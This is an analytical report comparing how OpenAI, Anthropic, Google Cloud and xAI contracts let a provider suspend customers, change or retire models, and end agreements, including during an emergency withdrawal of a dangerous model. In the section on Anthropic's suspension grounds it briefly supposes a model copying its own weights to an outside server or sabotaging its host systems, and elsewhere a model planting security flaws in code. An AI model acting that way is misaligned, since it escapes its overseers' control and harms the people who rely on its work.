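# Suspension, modification and termination rights in frontier AI providers' commercial terms

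## How businesses buy access to frontier models, and which documents govern it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers sell businesses access to them under contracts that let the developer suspend a customer, change or retire a model, and end the agreement. These rights mostly deal with ordinary commercial problems, such as unpaid bills, abuse and outdated products. They also matter for AI safety, because a developer might learn after release that a model is dangerous and want to make an emergency withdrawal. This means switching the model off for all commercial customers, with little or no notice, because of the risk the model itself poses.

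Cutting off a business's access to a frontier model is technically easy, because the business almost never holds a copy of the model. Its software sends requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and whoever runs the servers can stop responding. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone may download their files and nobody can recall the copies. A few cases fall in between. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, provide for "Licensed Materials", meaning software or data that customers install on their own machines. OpenAI can end that licence by written notice, but it then depends on the customer to delete the copies.

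The difficulty in cutting off a hosted model is legal and financial. A provider may owe its customers nothing if its contracts allow the cutoff. If they don't, the provider is in breach and may have to pay refunds or damages to many customers at once.

### Routes to a model

A retailer whose support desk uses a single model to answer customers can get access to that model in several ways, and the way it chooses determines whose contract applies.

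The quickest way to buy access is through the self-service API (application programming interface), the connection through which the retailer's software sends its requests. A developer opens an account, clicks to accept the standard terms and pays for usage, often in advance. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) cover such prepaid credits. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the undated text online on November 23, 2026, the agreement starts when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes sooner, and runs until one side ends it.

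A business that wants seats for its staff in a product such as ChatGPT Enterprise buys a subscription for a set term. The order form, a signed or online document, sets what the customer buys, for how long and at what price. It may also include a minimum commitment, an amount the customer promises to spend whether or not it uses the service. OpenAI puts API customers and ChatGPT Enterprise customers under the same main contract, its Services Agreement, so much of the difference between them lies in the order form. Under that contract, OpenAI also treats the web page where a self-service customer made the purchase as an order form.

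Large buyers negotiate their terms. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has an enterprise agreement for both sides to sign, and the products are specified in order forms that both sides also sign. ServiceNow, an enterprise software company, made a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026. The companies did not disclose its terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), though the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment.

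Finally, the retailer can buy through a cloud platform run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Its contract is then with the cloud company, which has a separate agreement with the developer that the retailer is not party to. Those agreements can change too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the two companies revised theirs on April 27, 2026, at least the third revision since the start of 2025. If a customer instead buys OpenAI's services from an ordinary reseller, it pays the reseller, but OpenAI's own Services Agreement still applies, and OpenAI treats the reseller's paperwork as the order form.

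The company that a customer contracts with also depends on where the customer is based. Anthropic contracts through an Irish company with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and through Anthropic, PBC with everyone else. OpenAI has a similar split, except that British customers contract with the American company under Irish law. Both developers use Californian law for the rest of the world. Even on standard terms, a worldwide withdrawal would therefore have to be valid under at least two legal systems.

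### The stack of documents

The retailer's contract is a pile of documents that refer to one another. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company's index page, lists nearly forty legal texts, of which only a few concern a business using the API. The usual pile looks like this:

| Document | What it settles | Rank in OpenAI's section 16.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Products, length of term, price, minimum commitment | 1 |
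| Service-specific terms | Extra rules for one product or feature | 2 |
| Main agreement | Suspension, changes, termination, liability | 3 |
| Usage policy and other policies | What customers may not do with the service | 4 |
| Service-level agreement (SLA) | Promised availability, and the remedy if the provider misses it | Not listed |
| Documentation | How the service works and what it offers | Not listed |

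The ranking matters when two documents conflict. Suppose the retailer's order form names its model and promises access to it for two years. OpenAI's general right to update its services is in the main agreement, which ranks two places lower, so the order form would prevail if the two actually conflicted. A usage policy ranks last, so OpenAI could not rely on it to take back something the main agreement grants. A special right to withdraw a model would be better placed in the service-specific terms, which outrank the main agreement.

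The service-specific terms appear twice in OpenAI's list, second by name and fourth because OpenAI defines its "Policies" to include them. Presumably the express mention prevails. A more serious problem is that the service terms open with a rule that they control over the customer's "Agreement". If that word means only the main text, the rule is consistent with section 16.2. But section 16.1 makes order forms part of the Agreement, and on that wider meaning, terms that OpenAI posts online would override an order form it had signed.

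The narrow meaning seems more likely to be right. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI holds each customer to the policies in force on the latest of the agreement's effective date, the date of the most recent order form and the date of the most recent renewal. Later updates don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, unless the update is made to comply with law or concerns a feature launched afterwards. It would be odd to protect signed order forms so carefully from new terms and then let any service term override them.

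Section 14.16 of Google Cloud's terms sets out which documents prevail if they conflict. Anthropic's Commercial Terms incorporate its usage policy, supported-regions policy, service-specific terms, data processing addendum and price page, but do not state which prevails. An arbitrator would have to read them together and look for an interpretation that fits them all. The customer could not count on the rule that an unclear clause is interpreted against whoever drafted it, because under section M.6 neither party counts as the drafter.

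Neither the SLA nor the documentation appears in OpenAI's list. The documentation still has some contractual effect, because OpenAI warrants in section 12.1 that its services will conform to it "in all material respects". That warranty may give the retailer little protection, since OpenAI writes the documentation and can revise it.

A provider that lacks a right it needs might try to add one by amending its terms. That takes time:

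- Anthropic can change its Commercial Terms for everyone on them 30 days after posting the new text, or immediately where a change in law or regulation prompts the update.
- OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of an update that it judges to affect customers materially, with an exception for legal compliance, and the exemption for signed order forms described above applies.

So if either company discovered a danger, it could not immediately add a new safety power to its contracts with existing customers. It would have to act on the rights it already had.

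### Suspension, modification, retirement and termination

Those rights fall under a few headings, and everyday speech blurs them. The retailer's support desk shows the differences.

In a suspension, the provider temporarily cuts off the retailer's access while the contract stays in force. The desk stops getting answers, perhaps for an hour and perhaps for weeks, but other customers of the same model are unaffected. In a modification, the retailer keeps its access but the provider changes the service or the model, so the desk's answers may differ from last week's. For instance, a new safety filter might refuse questions about cleaning chemicals that the retailer sells.

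Deprecation is an announcement that a model will be shut down on a later date. The model works until then, so the retailer has time to test a replacement. Retirement, which some contracts call discontinuation, is the shutdown itself, after which requests to the model fail. The retailer keeps its account and can move the desk to another model if a suitable one exists.

Termination ends the contract and the retailer's access to every model under it. Termination for cause means one side ends the contract because the other broke it or became insolvent. Termination for convenience needs no reason and usually takes effect after a notice period.

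Suspension and termination affect an individual customer, while retirement and many modifications affect everyone who uses a model. An emergency withdrawal also affects every user, since it is a retirement with almost no deprecation period. However, the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic act fastest are their suspension clauses, which refer to a single "Customer" and that customer's access. To withdraw a model from everyone, a provider must either use a customer-level power many thousands of times or find a basis for the withdrawal in its clauses about changing the service.

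### General availability and preview

The contractual promises a provider makes about a model depend partly on the model's release stage. A generally available product comes with all of them, while a preview, which companies also call a beta or early access, comes with few or none.

OpenAI classes anything it labels "alpha, beta, preview, early access, or evaluation" as Beta Services. In section 12.3 it reserves the right to change them at any time without notice and disclaims all liability for them. Customers who could otherwise leave after a material loss of functionality cannot do so if the lost feature was in beta. The OpenAI service terms also give no warranty that a beta service will run without interruption or ever reach general availability, and they exclude beta services from any promise by OpenAI to cover third-party claims against a customer.

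Section 12.3 also begins "Despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement", and order forms are part of the Agreement. That wording conflicts with the ranking in section 16.2, so even a signed order form might not protect a retailer that had built its support desk on a preview model.

The wording mentions changes but not withdrawal, so a determined customer could argue that withdrawal isn't covered, but would have little to win because no liability attaches. Withdrawing a model therefore carries the least contractual risk for the provider during preview, which gives a developer with doubts about a new model a legal reason to keep it there longer. The developer also has a commercial reason to move it out of preview, since businesses have good cause to avoid depending on a model that can be withdrawn without notice.

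### Versions of the terms, and private deals

Contract wording changes often, so a clause needs to be read with its date. OpenAI's Services Agreement replaced its older contract for businesses, the *Business Terms*, on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's developer forum. The PDF of the Services Agreement is version 050125, for May 2025. Quotations and section numbers for OpenAI follow this PDF unless a later date is given.

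The two generations differ in substance. The Business Terms allowed OpenAI to suspend or terminate to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to anyone, whatever the source of the risk. Version 050125 limits the equivalent power to risks that arise from the customer's own use.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, recorded the header of the agreement now in force, which gives an update date of December 1, 2025 and an effective date of January 1, 2026. The sections that matter most to a withdrawal appear unchanged, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A capture of August 19, 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026) quotes the customer's exit right from section 2.3 and the exclusion of indirect damages from section 14.1, and both quotations match the May 2025 text word for word.

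The evidence on sections 8 and 11 is weaker because it comes from a ConductAtlas summary that a language model wrote and no person checked. The summary lists three grounds for suspension (a legal requirement, a violation of the agreement or policies, and the need to prevent harm), the same number as the old section 8.2. It also gives the same 30-day deletion of customer data after termination and, as in section 14.2, a liability cap of twelve months' payments. A summary at this level of detail could easily miss a change to a definition, including the one that determines the exact scope of the harm ground.

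OpenAI continued to make small edits during 2026. The May edits were cosmetic, such as removing a phrase from the header. On June 13 OpenAI changed five of the document's 215 sentences, according to ConductAtlas's change log (2026), and ConductAtlas's *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) records one more change on July 2. Neither public entry shows the wording, but the August capture came after both dates, so its quoted sentences reflect those edits. The data processing addendum that took effect with the new agreement names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as OpenAI's contracting company outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland (OpenAI, 2025), whereas the May 2025 agreement named OpenAI, LLC.

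These are all standard terms, which a customer gets if it asks for nothing else. Contracts with the largest customers, which account for much of the revenue, are mostly private. One negotiated text is public, a version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for American government buyers. It is marked as approved by the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, on April 30, 2026. OpenAI kept the order of precedence in section 16.2 and the definition of the emergencies that justify a suspension, but changed other terms in the buyer's favour. It promised a pro rata refund if it discontinues a service the customer has contracted for, removed policy violations from the suspension grounds in section 8.2, and agreed that material updates to the contract need both parties' signatures. In an addendum, it also agreed that no material reduction in services takes effect on the government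 without an authorised official's prior express consent.

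## When a provider may suspend a customer's access

A provider can usually suspend a customer's access much faster than it can end the contract, since termination tends to require 30 days' notice or a breach that the customer has failed to fix. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to suspend customers who break their rules or don't pay. Their terms differ more on suspending customers who have done nothing wrong, which would include most customers if a model turned out to be dangerous.

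The table below compares the main clauses. Its Google Cloud entries use a version of the terms from between April 22 and October 13, 2025. That version covers Looker, a data analysis product, but not Google Workspace. According to Google Cloud's published change summary, Looker joined the terms on April 22 and Workspace on October 13.

| | OpenAI, section 8.2 | Anthropic, section I.3 | Google Cloud, sections 4.1 and 4.2 |
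|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Any violation of the agreement or policies | Reasonable belief that the customer or a user is violating the law, the policies or the use restrictions | A policy violation that continues 24 hours after Google asks for a correction; at once for a breach of section 3.3 or the service-specific terms |
| Danger | Suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency" | Reasonable belief in "a risk to or attack on any of the Services" | Reasonable belief that suspension is needed to protect the services, their infrastructure or other customers; suspected break-in |
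| Other grounds | Legal requirement | Legal prohibition, material rise in cost, loss of a supplier | Legal requirement |
| Advance notice | Reasonable efforts, with an exception for urgent cases | None promised | 24 hours under 4.1, none under 4.2 |
| Restoring access | Reasonable efforts once the customer has fixed the problem | Reasonable efforts once the cause is cured, if it can be | Google must lift the suspension once the cause is resolved |

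Google edited section 4 in October 2025 to include Workspace, so its current wording may differ slightly. The change summary lists no other edit to that section up to June 2026, and a sentence-by-sentence comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows no change to it in Google's September 2, 2026 revision. If a customer signed an offline version of Google's terms, that version applies instead, and its suspension clause may be different.

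### Broken rules

OpenAI can suspend a customer that "violates the Agreement or OpenAI Policies". A single minor violation is enough, whereas OpenAI's older Business Terms, dated November 14, 2023, required "repeated or material violations" of the policies. For example, the OpenAI service terms of November 13, 2026 require customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated. If the retailer used such a voice on its phone line without the disclosure, OpenAI could also suspend its access to the text model behind the support desk.

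The retailer is also responsible for what its shoppers do, because OpenAI holds each customer responsible for all activity under its account. If the problem comes from one person's account, Section 8.1 lets OpenAI ask the customer to suspend only that account, and OpenAI can suspend it directly if the customer doesn't act promptly. This helps a company whose employees each have a ChatGPT login, but it does little for the retailer, whose shoppers type into a chat window and have no individual accounts to suspend.

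OpenAI can't easily put existing customers in breach by changing its policies, because new policies mostly don't bind them until they renew. xAI's enterprise agreement, by contrast, requires customers to follow the acceptable use policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so a new rule can put an existing customer in breach. xAI also puts beta products under separate terms, so any protections against suspension in the enterprise agreement may not cover a preview model.

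Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a violation is taking place. If it reasonably but wrongly concludes that the retailer is using Claude's answers to train a rival model, the suspension is still valid. OpenAI's clause doesn't allow for such mistakes, so a customer that OpenAI suspended by mistake would have a better claim for breach of contract.

Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. This duty is in section D.2, one of the three sections whose violation justifies suspension, so a customer that refuses such a request could probably be suspended for the refusal alone.

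Google seems free to suspend a customer immediately when the customer itself breaks the acceptable use policy, although its terms also provide for a warning. Section 4.1 requires Google to notify a customer whose use violates the policy and ask for a correction, and it allows suspension only if the violation continues after 24 hours. But section 4.2 allows immediate suspension for a breach of section 3.3, "notwithstanding" section 4.1, and section 3.3 forbids customers to use the services in violation of the policy.

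Section 4.1 still has some effect on this reading. Section 3.3 applies to what customers do and what they "allow" their users to do. If a shopper abused the support desk without the retailer's knowledge, the retailer probably wouldn't have breached section 3.3, and Google would have to give the retailer 24 hours to deal with the shopper unless one of the other emergency grounds applied.

Google added section 4.3, on generative AI safety and abuse, on October 17, 2024. It lets Google log a customer's prompts when its automated tools detect possible abuse, and it overrides another clause on how Google handles prompts. Although the section is among the suspension clauses, it gives Google no new power to suspend anyone. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps the prompt logs for up to 30 days in the region the customer has chosen and doesn't train models on them.

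Google can use the logs as evidence when it acts under sections 4.1 and 4.2. But it may log prompts under section 4.3 "solely" to determine whether a violation has occurred, which seems to rule out using the logs to study why the model gave a dangerous answer to a customer who had followed the rules.

### Late payment

OpenAI can suspend or terminate the services if a customer's fees are past due, and Anthropic has a similar right under section H.3 of its terms. Neither has to warn the customer first. OpenAI's 2023 terms required written notice before suspension for late payment.

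Google protects customers who dispute a bill better than OpenAI does. Google doesn't count an amount as late if the customer disputed it in good faith before the due date. OpenAI tells customers to pay the undisputed part of an invoice, which implies that they may withhold the rest, but its right to suspend has no exception for disputed amounts.

Google extended its right to suspend on September 2, 2026. It can now suspend a customer that hasn't missed a payment, if the customer pays by a delayed method such as bank transfer and Google reasonably determines that there is a risk of non-payment. The new wording also lets Google suspend part of a customer's use, whereas the old wording referred to suspending "the Services".

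Customers who pay in advance can't fall behind on payments, but a suspension may still cost them money. OpenAI's service credit terms of January 1, 2026 allow the company to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance along with their access, to the extent the law permits.

### OpenAI's "Security Emergency"

For a dangerous model, the most important ground is OpenAI's right to suspend a customer when this is "necessary to prevent or terminate a Security Emergency". Section 17 defines the term as "use of the Services by Customer or a Customer End User" that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights, or liability. Any of these outcomes can affect OpenAI, the services or a third party.

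Under this definition, OpenAI can act before any harm occurs, even if the people at risk have no connection to the customer. Anyone who uses the customer's application counts as an End User. If a shopper manipulated the retailer's support desk into explaining how to make a toxic gas, OpenAI could suspend the retailer even though the retailer had done nothing wrong.

It is much stricter about the source of the risk, which has to be use by that customer or its users. Suppose OpenAI's researchers discovered that the model would explain the gas to anyone who phrased the question in a certain way, but nobody using the retailer's support desk had asked. The danger would come from the model, and the retailer's use of it would not have changed.

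OpenAI would have two arguments for suspending the retailer anyway:

- The definition refers to use, not misuse. If a model planted security flaws in the code it wrote, a software company could create a credible risk of harm just by using the model as intended.
- OpenAI may suspend access to "prevent" a Security Emergency, so it doesn't need to wait for a dangerous use to occur. Any shopper could find the right phrasing tomorrow, and cutting off the support desk would stop them.

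The first argument seems sound, but only for customers whose normal use is hazardous. Answering a shopper's question about a late parcel, for example, doesn't put anyone at risk.

 

The second argument would cover more cases, since almost any public application could attract a malicious user. But a suspension must be "necessary", and OpenAI promises to use reasonable efforts to tailor it narrowly. If a filter on questions about chemicals would remove the danger, cutting off the whole support desk would be hard to justify. The argument is also weakened by the restoration clause, in which OpenAI agrees to help restore access once it "verifies Customer has resolved the condition requiring suspension". That implies the customer can resolve the condition, but the retailer can't retrain OpenAI's model, even though it can block an abusive shopper.

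OpenAI would not have faced these difficulties under its 2023 Business Terms. Those terms allowed suspension for a "credible risk of harm" whether or not the risk was linked to the customer's use, so they covered a risk from the model itself. OpenAI did not have to show that suspension was necessary or tailor it to the risk. Its main procedural duty was to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and give it a chance to resolve the issue before suspension.

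The Services Agreement of May 2025 therefore removed a power that would have been useful to OpenAI in an emergency. OpenAI may have given it up to attract more business customers, who have good reason to dislike an open-ended right to shut them down. The agreement also made ordinary enforcement somewhat easier for OpenAI by dropping the seriousness test for violations and the written notice requirement for late payment.

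### Whether the 2026 agreement keeps the definition

The agreement that took effect on January 1, 2026 probably keeps the narrow definition, but the machine-written summary by ConductAtlas is too general to confirm this.

The April 2026 version for American government buyers, which keeps the definition word for word, is better evidence. That version names the same contracting company as OpenAI's newer data processing addendum, so OpenAI seems to have prepared it from its newer template. OpenAI could have changed the definition for commercial customers alone, but there is no sign that it did.

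The government text is also stricter in that OpenAI may suspend access only for as long as reasonably necessary to address the cause and has no express right to suspend for late payment. The edits are slightly inconsistent. OpenAI deleted customer violations from the grounds in section 8.2, but an attached addendum subjects any suspension for a violation to the government's disputes procedure, and section 16.12 still includes a warning that use outside the supported countries may lead to suspension under section 8. A government buyer would argue that neither passage restores the deleted ground.

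### Risks to the service

Anthropic's equivalent ground does not depend on the customer's behaviour. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". If hackers attacked the API, Anthropic could suspend the retailer and every other customer to protect its systems, even if they had no connection to the attack.

A risk "to" the Services may not include a risk to the public from what a model helps someone do. The Services are Anthropic's API keys and other offerings, together with the related tools and documentation. An overload, a stolen key or an intrusion is clearly a risk to them. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the people in danger are members of the public, and few people would describe that in ordinary English as a risk to the API.

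Some dangerous models would still meet the test. A model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, or to sabotage the systems it runs on, would threaten Anthropic's services directly. Anthropic could suspend access if it reasonably believed this was happening. From a safety point of view, it is odd that the clause works better when a model endangers Anthropic than when it endangers everyone else.

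Anthropic could argue for a broader reading of the clause because "risk" must mean something more than "attack", or the clause would not need both words. It does mean more, but the narrow reading already allows for that, since an overload is a risk without being an attack. Anthropic could also argue that a scandal or a lawsuit over a dangerous model would put the whole business at risk. On that reading, almost any serious problem would be a ground for suspension, and the more specific grounds that follow would be almost redundant.

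A stranger argument relies on section M.6, which provides that "or" is "not limiting". Since Anthropic joins its grounds for suspension with "or", it might claim that they are only examples. An arbitrator is unlikely to accept this, because a list of grounds that excludes nothing would be pointless. "Not limiting" more likely means that two alternatives can both apply at once. However, the customer would have to rely on the meaning of the words, because neither side counts as the drafter and any ambiguity would therefore not be read against Anthropic.

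Google's wording falls between the other two. Google can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes this is needed to protect the services, the infrastructure behind them, "or any other customer of the Services (or their end users)". Google revised this ground on July 12, 2023, according to its change summary. Like Anthropic, Google doesn't have to link the danger to the customer's conduct, but it can also act to protect some people outside the company.

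Those people have to be other customers or their users. A model that leaked one company's data into another company's answers would qualify, since suspending either company might protect the other. The list doesn't include the general public or the customer that Google wants to suspend, so Google couldn't rely on these words to protect the retailer from bad advice from its own support desk. Google would have to argue that the model threatened the services themselves. It would then face another form of the problem with the word "to", because protecting a service isn't the same as protecting people from it.

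### Costs and suppliers

In the clauses compared here, Anthropic has two further grounds for suspension that OpenAI and Google lack, and both can affect customers who have broken no rules.

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that serving that customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". It doesn't define "material" or name a baseline for the comparison. The clause might cover a customer whose unusual usage forces Anthropic to rent expensive extra servers. It might also cover a dangerous model that Anthropic could keep safe only by paying people to review its answers, since that would raise the cost of providing the model. But Anthropic would then be suspending customers to save money on safeguards, which would be awkward to defend in public even if the contract allowed it.

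The other ground applies when a supplier suspends or terminates Anthropic's use of something it needs to give the customer access, such as rented servers. This ground doesn't depend on what Anthropic believes or why the supplier acted. If a data centre company refused to keep running a model that it considered dangerous, Anthropic could suspend the affected customers without having to show that the model was a risk to its services. But Anthropic couldn't plan on using this ground, because the supplier would make the decision.

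### How much the provider can cut off, and how suddenly

All three providers can restrict access without fully suspending it. OpenAI may "limit or suspend" access, and Anthropic and Google may suspend all or part of what a customer uses. A provider could therefore block one model and leave the others available, so the retailer could move its support desk to another model instead of closing it.

Only OpenAI promises to keep a suspension narrow, and only in a Security Emergency. When a customer has broken a rule, OpenAI has no duty to keep the suspension proportionate to the violation. Once it has suspended a customer under section 8, OpenAI may also share information about the customer's abusive inputs and outputs where the law requires it or where sharing is reasonably necessary to protect the services or other people.

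A suspension by Google can do much wider damage, because its terms cover a whole cloud platform. The retailer may keep its website and stock database in the same project as its support desk. When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the workloads and users lose access, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Suspending one person can have the same effect if that person is the project's only owner. Google may limit a suspension to part of a customer's use, but section 4 doesn't oblige it to.

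OpenAI promises more than the other providers about notice in emergencies. It agrees to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before suspending access, and it may skip the warning only "to the extent reasonably necessary". This promise would probably be easy to keep in a real emergency, since an email takes a few minutes to send.

Anthropic does not promise advance notice of a suspension. It agrees to use reasonable efforts to provide written notice and to resume access "as soon as reasonably possible" once the cause of the suspension has been cured. The punctuation leaves open whether that timing applies to the notice too, in which case Anthropic could wait until the problem was over before writing to the customer. Anthropic surely didn't intend this, but a customer that learned of a suspension only when its software stopped working would struggle to show a breach.

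Google gives no advance notice of an immediate suspension under section 4.2. If the customer asks for the reason afterwards, Google must give it as soon as reasonably possible unless the law prohibits this. In practice, Google emails the project's owner. Google told customers on a 2024 support page that it might suspend a project without warning if a violation created an emergency security issue, and that its staff would answer an appeal within two business days. That is a long wait for a retailer whose shoppers can't reach anyone in the meantime.

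### Getting access back

The duty to restore access shows most clearly what kind of problem each company had in mind. OpenAI's duty depends on the customer solving the problem. Google's is the firmest, because Google "will lift" a suspension under section 4.2 once the circumstances behind it have been resolved, whoever resolves them, and the clause doesn't mention reasonable efforts.

Anthropic's terms deal most realistically with problems that nobody can solve, because they require Anthropic to resume access only after the cause is cured, "where curable". If Anthropic validly suspended access to a model and then found that the model could not be made safe, it would have no duty to restore access. OpenAI's terms have no similar wording. OpenAI would also have no clear duty to restore access while the danger continued, but a permanent suspension is hard to distinguish from a retirement, and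 customers could fairly argue that OpenAI should have used its rights to change the service instead.

Anthropic also disclaims all liability for the consequences of a suspension, a sentence that neither OpenAI nor Google has in its suspension clauses.

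## Changing, replacing and retiring a model

A provider can retire a model, which takes it away from every customer without suspending any of them. To do so, the provider doesn't need to show that a customer has done anything wrong or that its own systems are under attack. The main legal limits on retirement are promises of notice and any document that entitles the customer to a particular model.

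### OpenAI's right to update its services

Section 2.3 of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets OpenAI "update the Services periodically" and puts no limit on what an update can change. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to choose to leave on thirty days' written notice.

OpenAI doesn't have to send this email before the update, so it could remove a model on a Monday morning and email the retailer that afternoon. The retailer would have until the following Monday to test a replacement and decide whether to leave. If it left, the contract would run for thirty more days without the model. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, however, section 5.1 lets customers terminate without the thirty-day wait.

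It is unclear whether removing one model counts as a material reduction. The agreement defines "Services" as everything OpenAI offers businesses and developers, and OpenAI would measure the loss against that whole range. For example, GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. Few customers could complain that OpenAI's services as a whole would do less after that change.

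A customer could reply that section 2.3 lacks the words "taken as a whole", which section 5.1 uses in testing whether OpenAI has weakened the security of its services. Section 2.3 also excludes updates to beta "features" from the exit right, which would be unnecessary if losing a single feature could never trigger it. The customer's reading is probably the better one, so the loss of one model can be enough. The customer would still have to show that the loss was material, which is hard when the replacement is stronger.

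The case is easier when there is no replacement. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove its Sora 2 video models and their API on September 24. The August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists no recommended replacement. A business that made videos with Sora lost that function entirely.

An emergency withdrawal might resemble the Sora case more than the GPT-5 case. If OpenAI withdrew its most capable model because of what the model could do, any safe replacement would have to do less, and customers could fairly argue that functionality had fallen. Even then, section 2.3 gives them only a right to leave, and OpenAI would not have breached it by removing the model.

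Section 2.3 also covers changes that leave a model running, such as a new filter on questions about chemicals. Most customers would never notice the filter. The retailer might well call it a material reduction, but couldn't stop OpenAI from adding it.

OpenAI's terms are more specific about infringement. If OpenAI reasonably believes that someone is likely to sue over infringement by a service, section 13.3 requires it to obtain the necessary rights or to replace or modify the service, and allows termination if none of these is practicable. The terms have no matching clause for a dangerous model, so OpenAI would have to rely on the general wording of section 2.3.

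### Google's 12-month promise

Google promises much more notice than OpenAI does. Section 1.4(a) of the Google Cloud terms, in the 2025 version compared above, lets Google make "commercially reasonable updates" to the services. But under section 1.4(e), Google must notify customers at least 12 months before discontinuing a service or "associated material functionality", unless it provides a "materially similar" replacement. It also promises 12 months' notice before significantly changing an API in a way that would break customers' code.

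The clause containing this promise was already in Google Cloud's August 2020 terms, under a different number. The terms Google filed for British public buyers in January 2026 repeat it with the same exceptions.

Google's own practice suggests that a widely used model on Vertex AI, its AI platform, should qualify as material functionality. The Vertex AI deprecation page refers to section 1.4(e) and lists individual features under it. For example, Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, a tool for explaining a model's predictions, on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down exactly a year later, giving that tool the full 12 months. Google could argue that a single model is neither a service nor material functionality because Vertex AI offers many models, but its treatment of individual features makes that argument harder.

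Three exceptions allow Google to act sooner. One is for changes "required to comply with applicable law", so legal advice that retiring a model would be merely prudent would not be enough.

Google can also move faster to "address a material security risk". It doesn't have to wait for an attack, and the clause doesn't specify whose security must be at risk. How useful this exception is in an emergency depends on whether a danger to the public counts as a "security" risk.

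The widest exception lets Google "avoid a substantial economic or material technical burden". Every old model occupies chips that could run a newer one, so Google could claim a burden almost whenever it retires a model. On that reading the promise would rarely bind Google, because companies rarely discontinue services that are cheap to run and profitable. A court would probably look for a burden beyond ordinary running costs, such as maintaining obsolete hardware for a few customers.

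Google doesn't have to tell customers which exception it is relying on, and section 1.4(e) doesn't set a shorter notice period for these cases. But the exceptions lift only the 12-month limit. The power to make the change still seems to come from section 1.4(a), so the change has to be commercially reasonable.

### How Imagen's 98 days fit a 12-month promise

Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI* (2026) records that Google deprecated 14 endpoints for its image models on March 24, 2026. An endpoint is the address to which software sends its requests, and each of these corresponded to a particular version of a model. The list included three versions of Imagen 4. Google advised customers to switch before June 30, 98 days later, "to avoid service disruption". All 14 endpoints were generally available, so the exclusion of previews from section 1.4(e) did not apply.

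Google recommended Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as the replacement for all 14 endpoints. If that model was materially similar to those it replaced, section 1.4(e) did not require any notice, and Google gave more than it had to by allowing 98 days.

The two models are probably materially similar for customers who only generate images from text descriptions, but some customers had other needs. One customer's post on Google's developer forum, *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, described an app that lets users mark the part of an image they want to change, known as a mask. The customer wrote that the replacement didn't appear to accept masks and that Google's public documentation still showed no retirement date for the old model. Another customer, whose clients needed their models hosted in Canada, wrote in *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives* that Imagen 4 seemed to be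 the only image generator available there.

The contract doesn't define "materially similar", so the outcome depends on what one compares. Google would compare the products as a whole, since both generate and edit images. The customer that uses mask editing would argue that the clause refers to a similar "Service or functionality", so a material function needs its own similar replacement. That argument fits the text well if mask editing is material. The argument about Canadian hosting is weaker because it concerns where the model runs, although a client that insists on Canadian hosting has no use for a model hosted elsewhere.

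The first customer could also argue that Google's promise about API changes that break existing code applied here. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image takes requests through a different method from the one the app used, so the developers would have to rewrite their code, and the promise has no exception for replacements. Google could reply that it had only removed some models from the API, not changed the API itself. It could also claim a substantial economic or technical burden. The release notes name the replacement but don't give a contractual ground for the timetable.

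Section 1.4(e) also does not require a replacement to remain available for any minimum period. Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to retire on October 2, 2026, about three months after the Imagen deadline. It later extended the date to March 15, 2027, according to the September 14 entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In February 2026, Google had already told users of several preview image endpoints to switch to either Imagen 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It deprecated Imagen 4 five weeks later.

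Google seems to treat models differently from its other cloud products. In February 2026, it gave a year's notice that it would retire the older version of Vertex AI Feature Store, which stores data for machine learning, even though it had launched a successor in 2023. Google could have given much less notice under the argument that would justify the Imagen timetable.

Customers of the Gemini API, Google's separate service for developers, got shorter notice for some of the same models. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces a changelog entry of June 15, 2026, in which Google gave 15 days' notice that it would shut down Veo 2 and two versions of Veo 3, its video models, on June 30. In March, Google had given Vertex AI customers the same deadline for those models. The 12-month promise is in the Google Cloud terms, so to rely on it, a Gemini API customer would first have to show that those terms governed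 its purchase.

### Previews in practice

Section 1.4(e) doesn't apply to anything that Google has not yet made generally available, and Google Cloud repeats this exclusion in its list of covered services. Google used this exclusion in 2026, giving customers 30 days to leave a group of preview image endpoints in February and a group of preview video endpoints in March. OpenAI warns that it may retire a preview with much shorter notice than other models, "such as 2 weeks".

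Developers often release their most capable models as previews first. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview in February 2026 and described it as the company's most advanced reasoning model. Google did not promise customers notice at that stage, which is convenient for safety because the preview stage is also when a developer has the least experience of how people will use the model.

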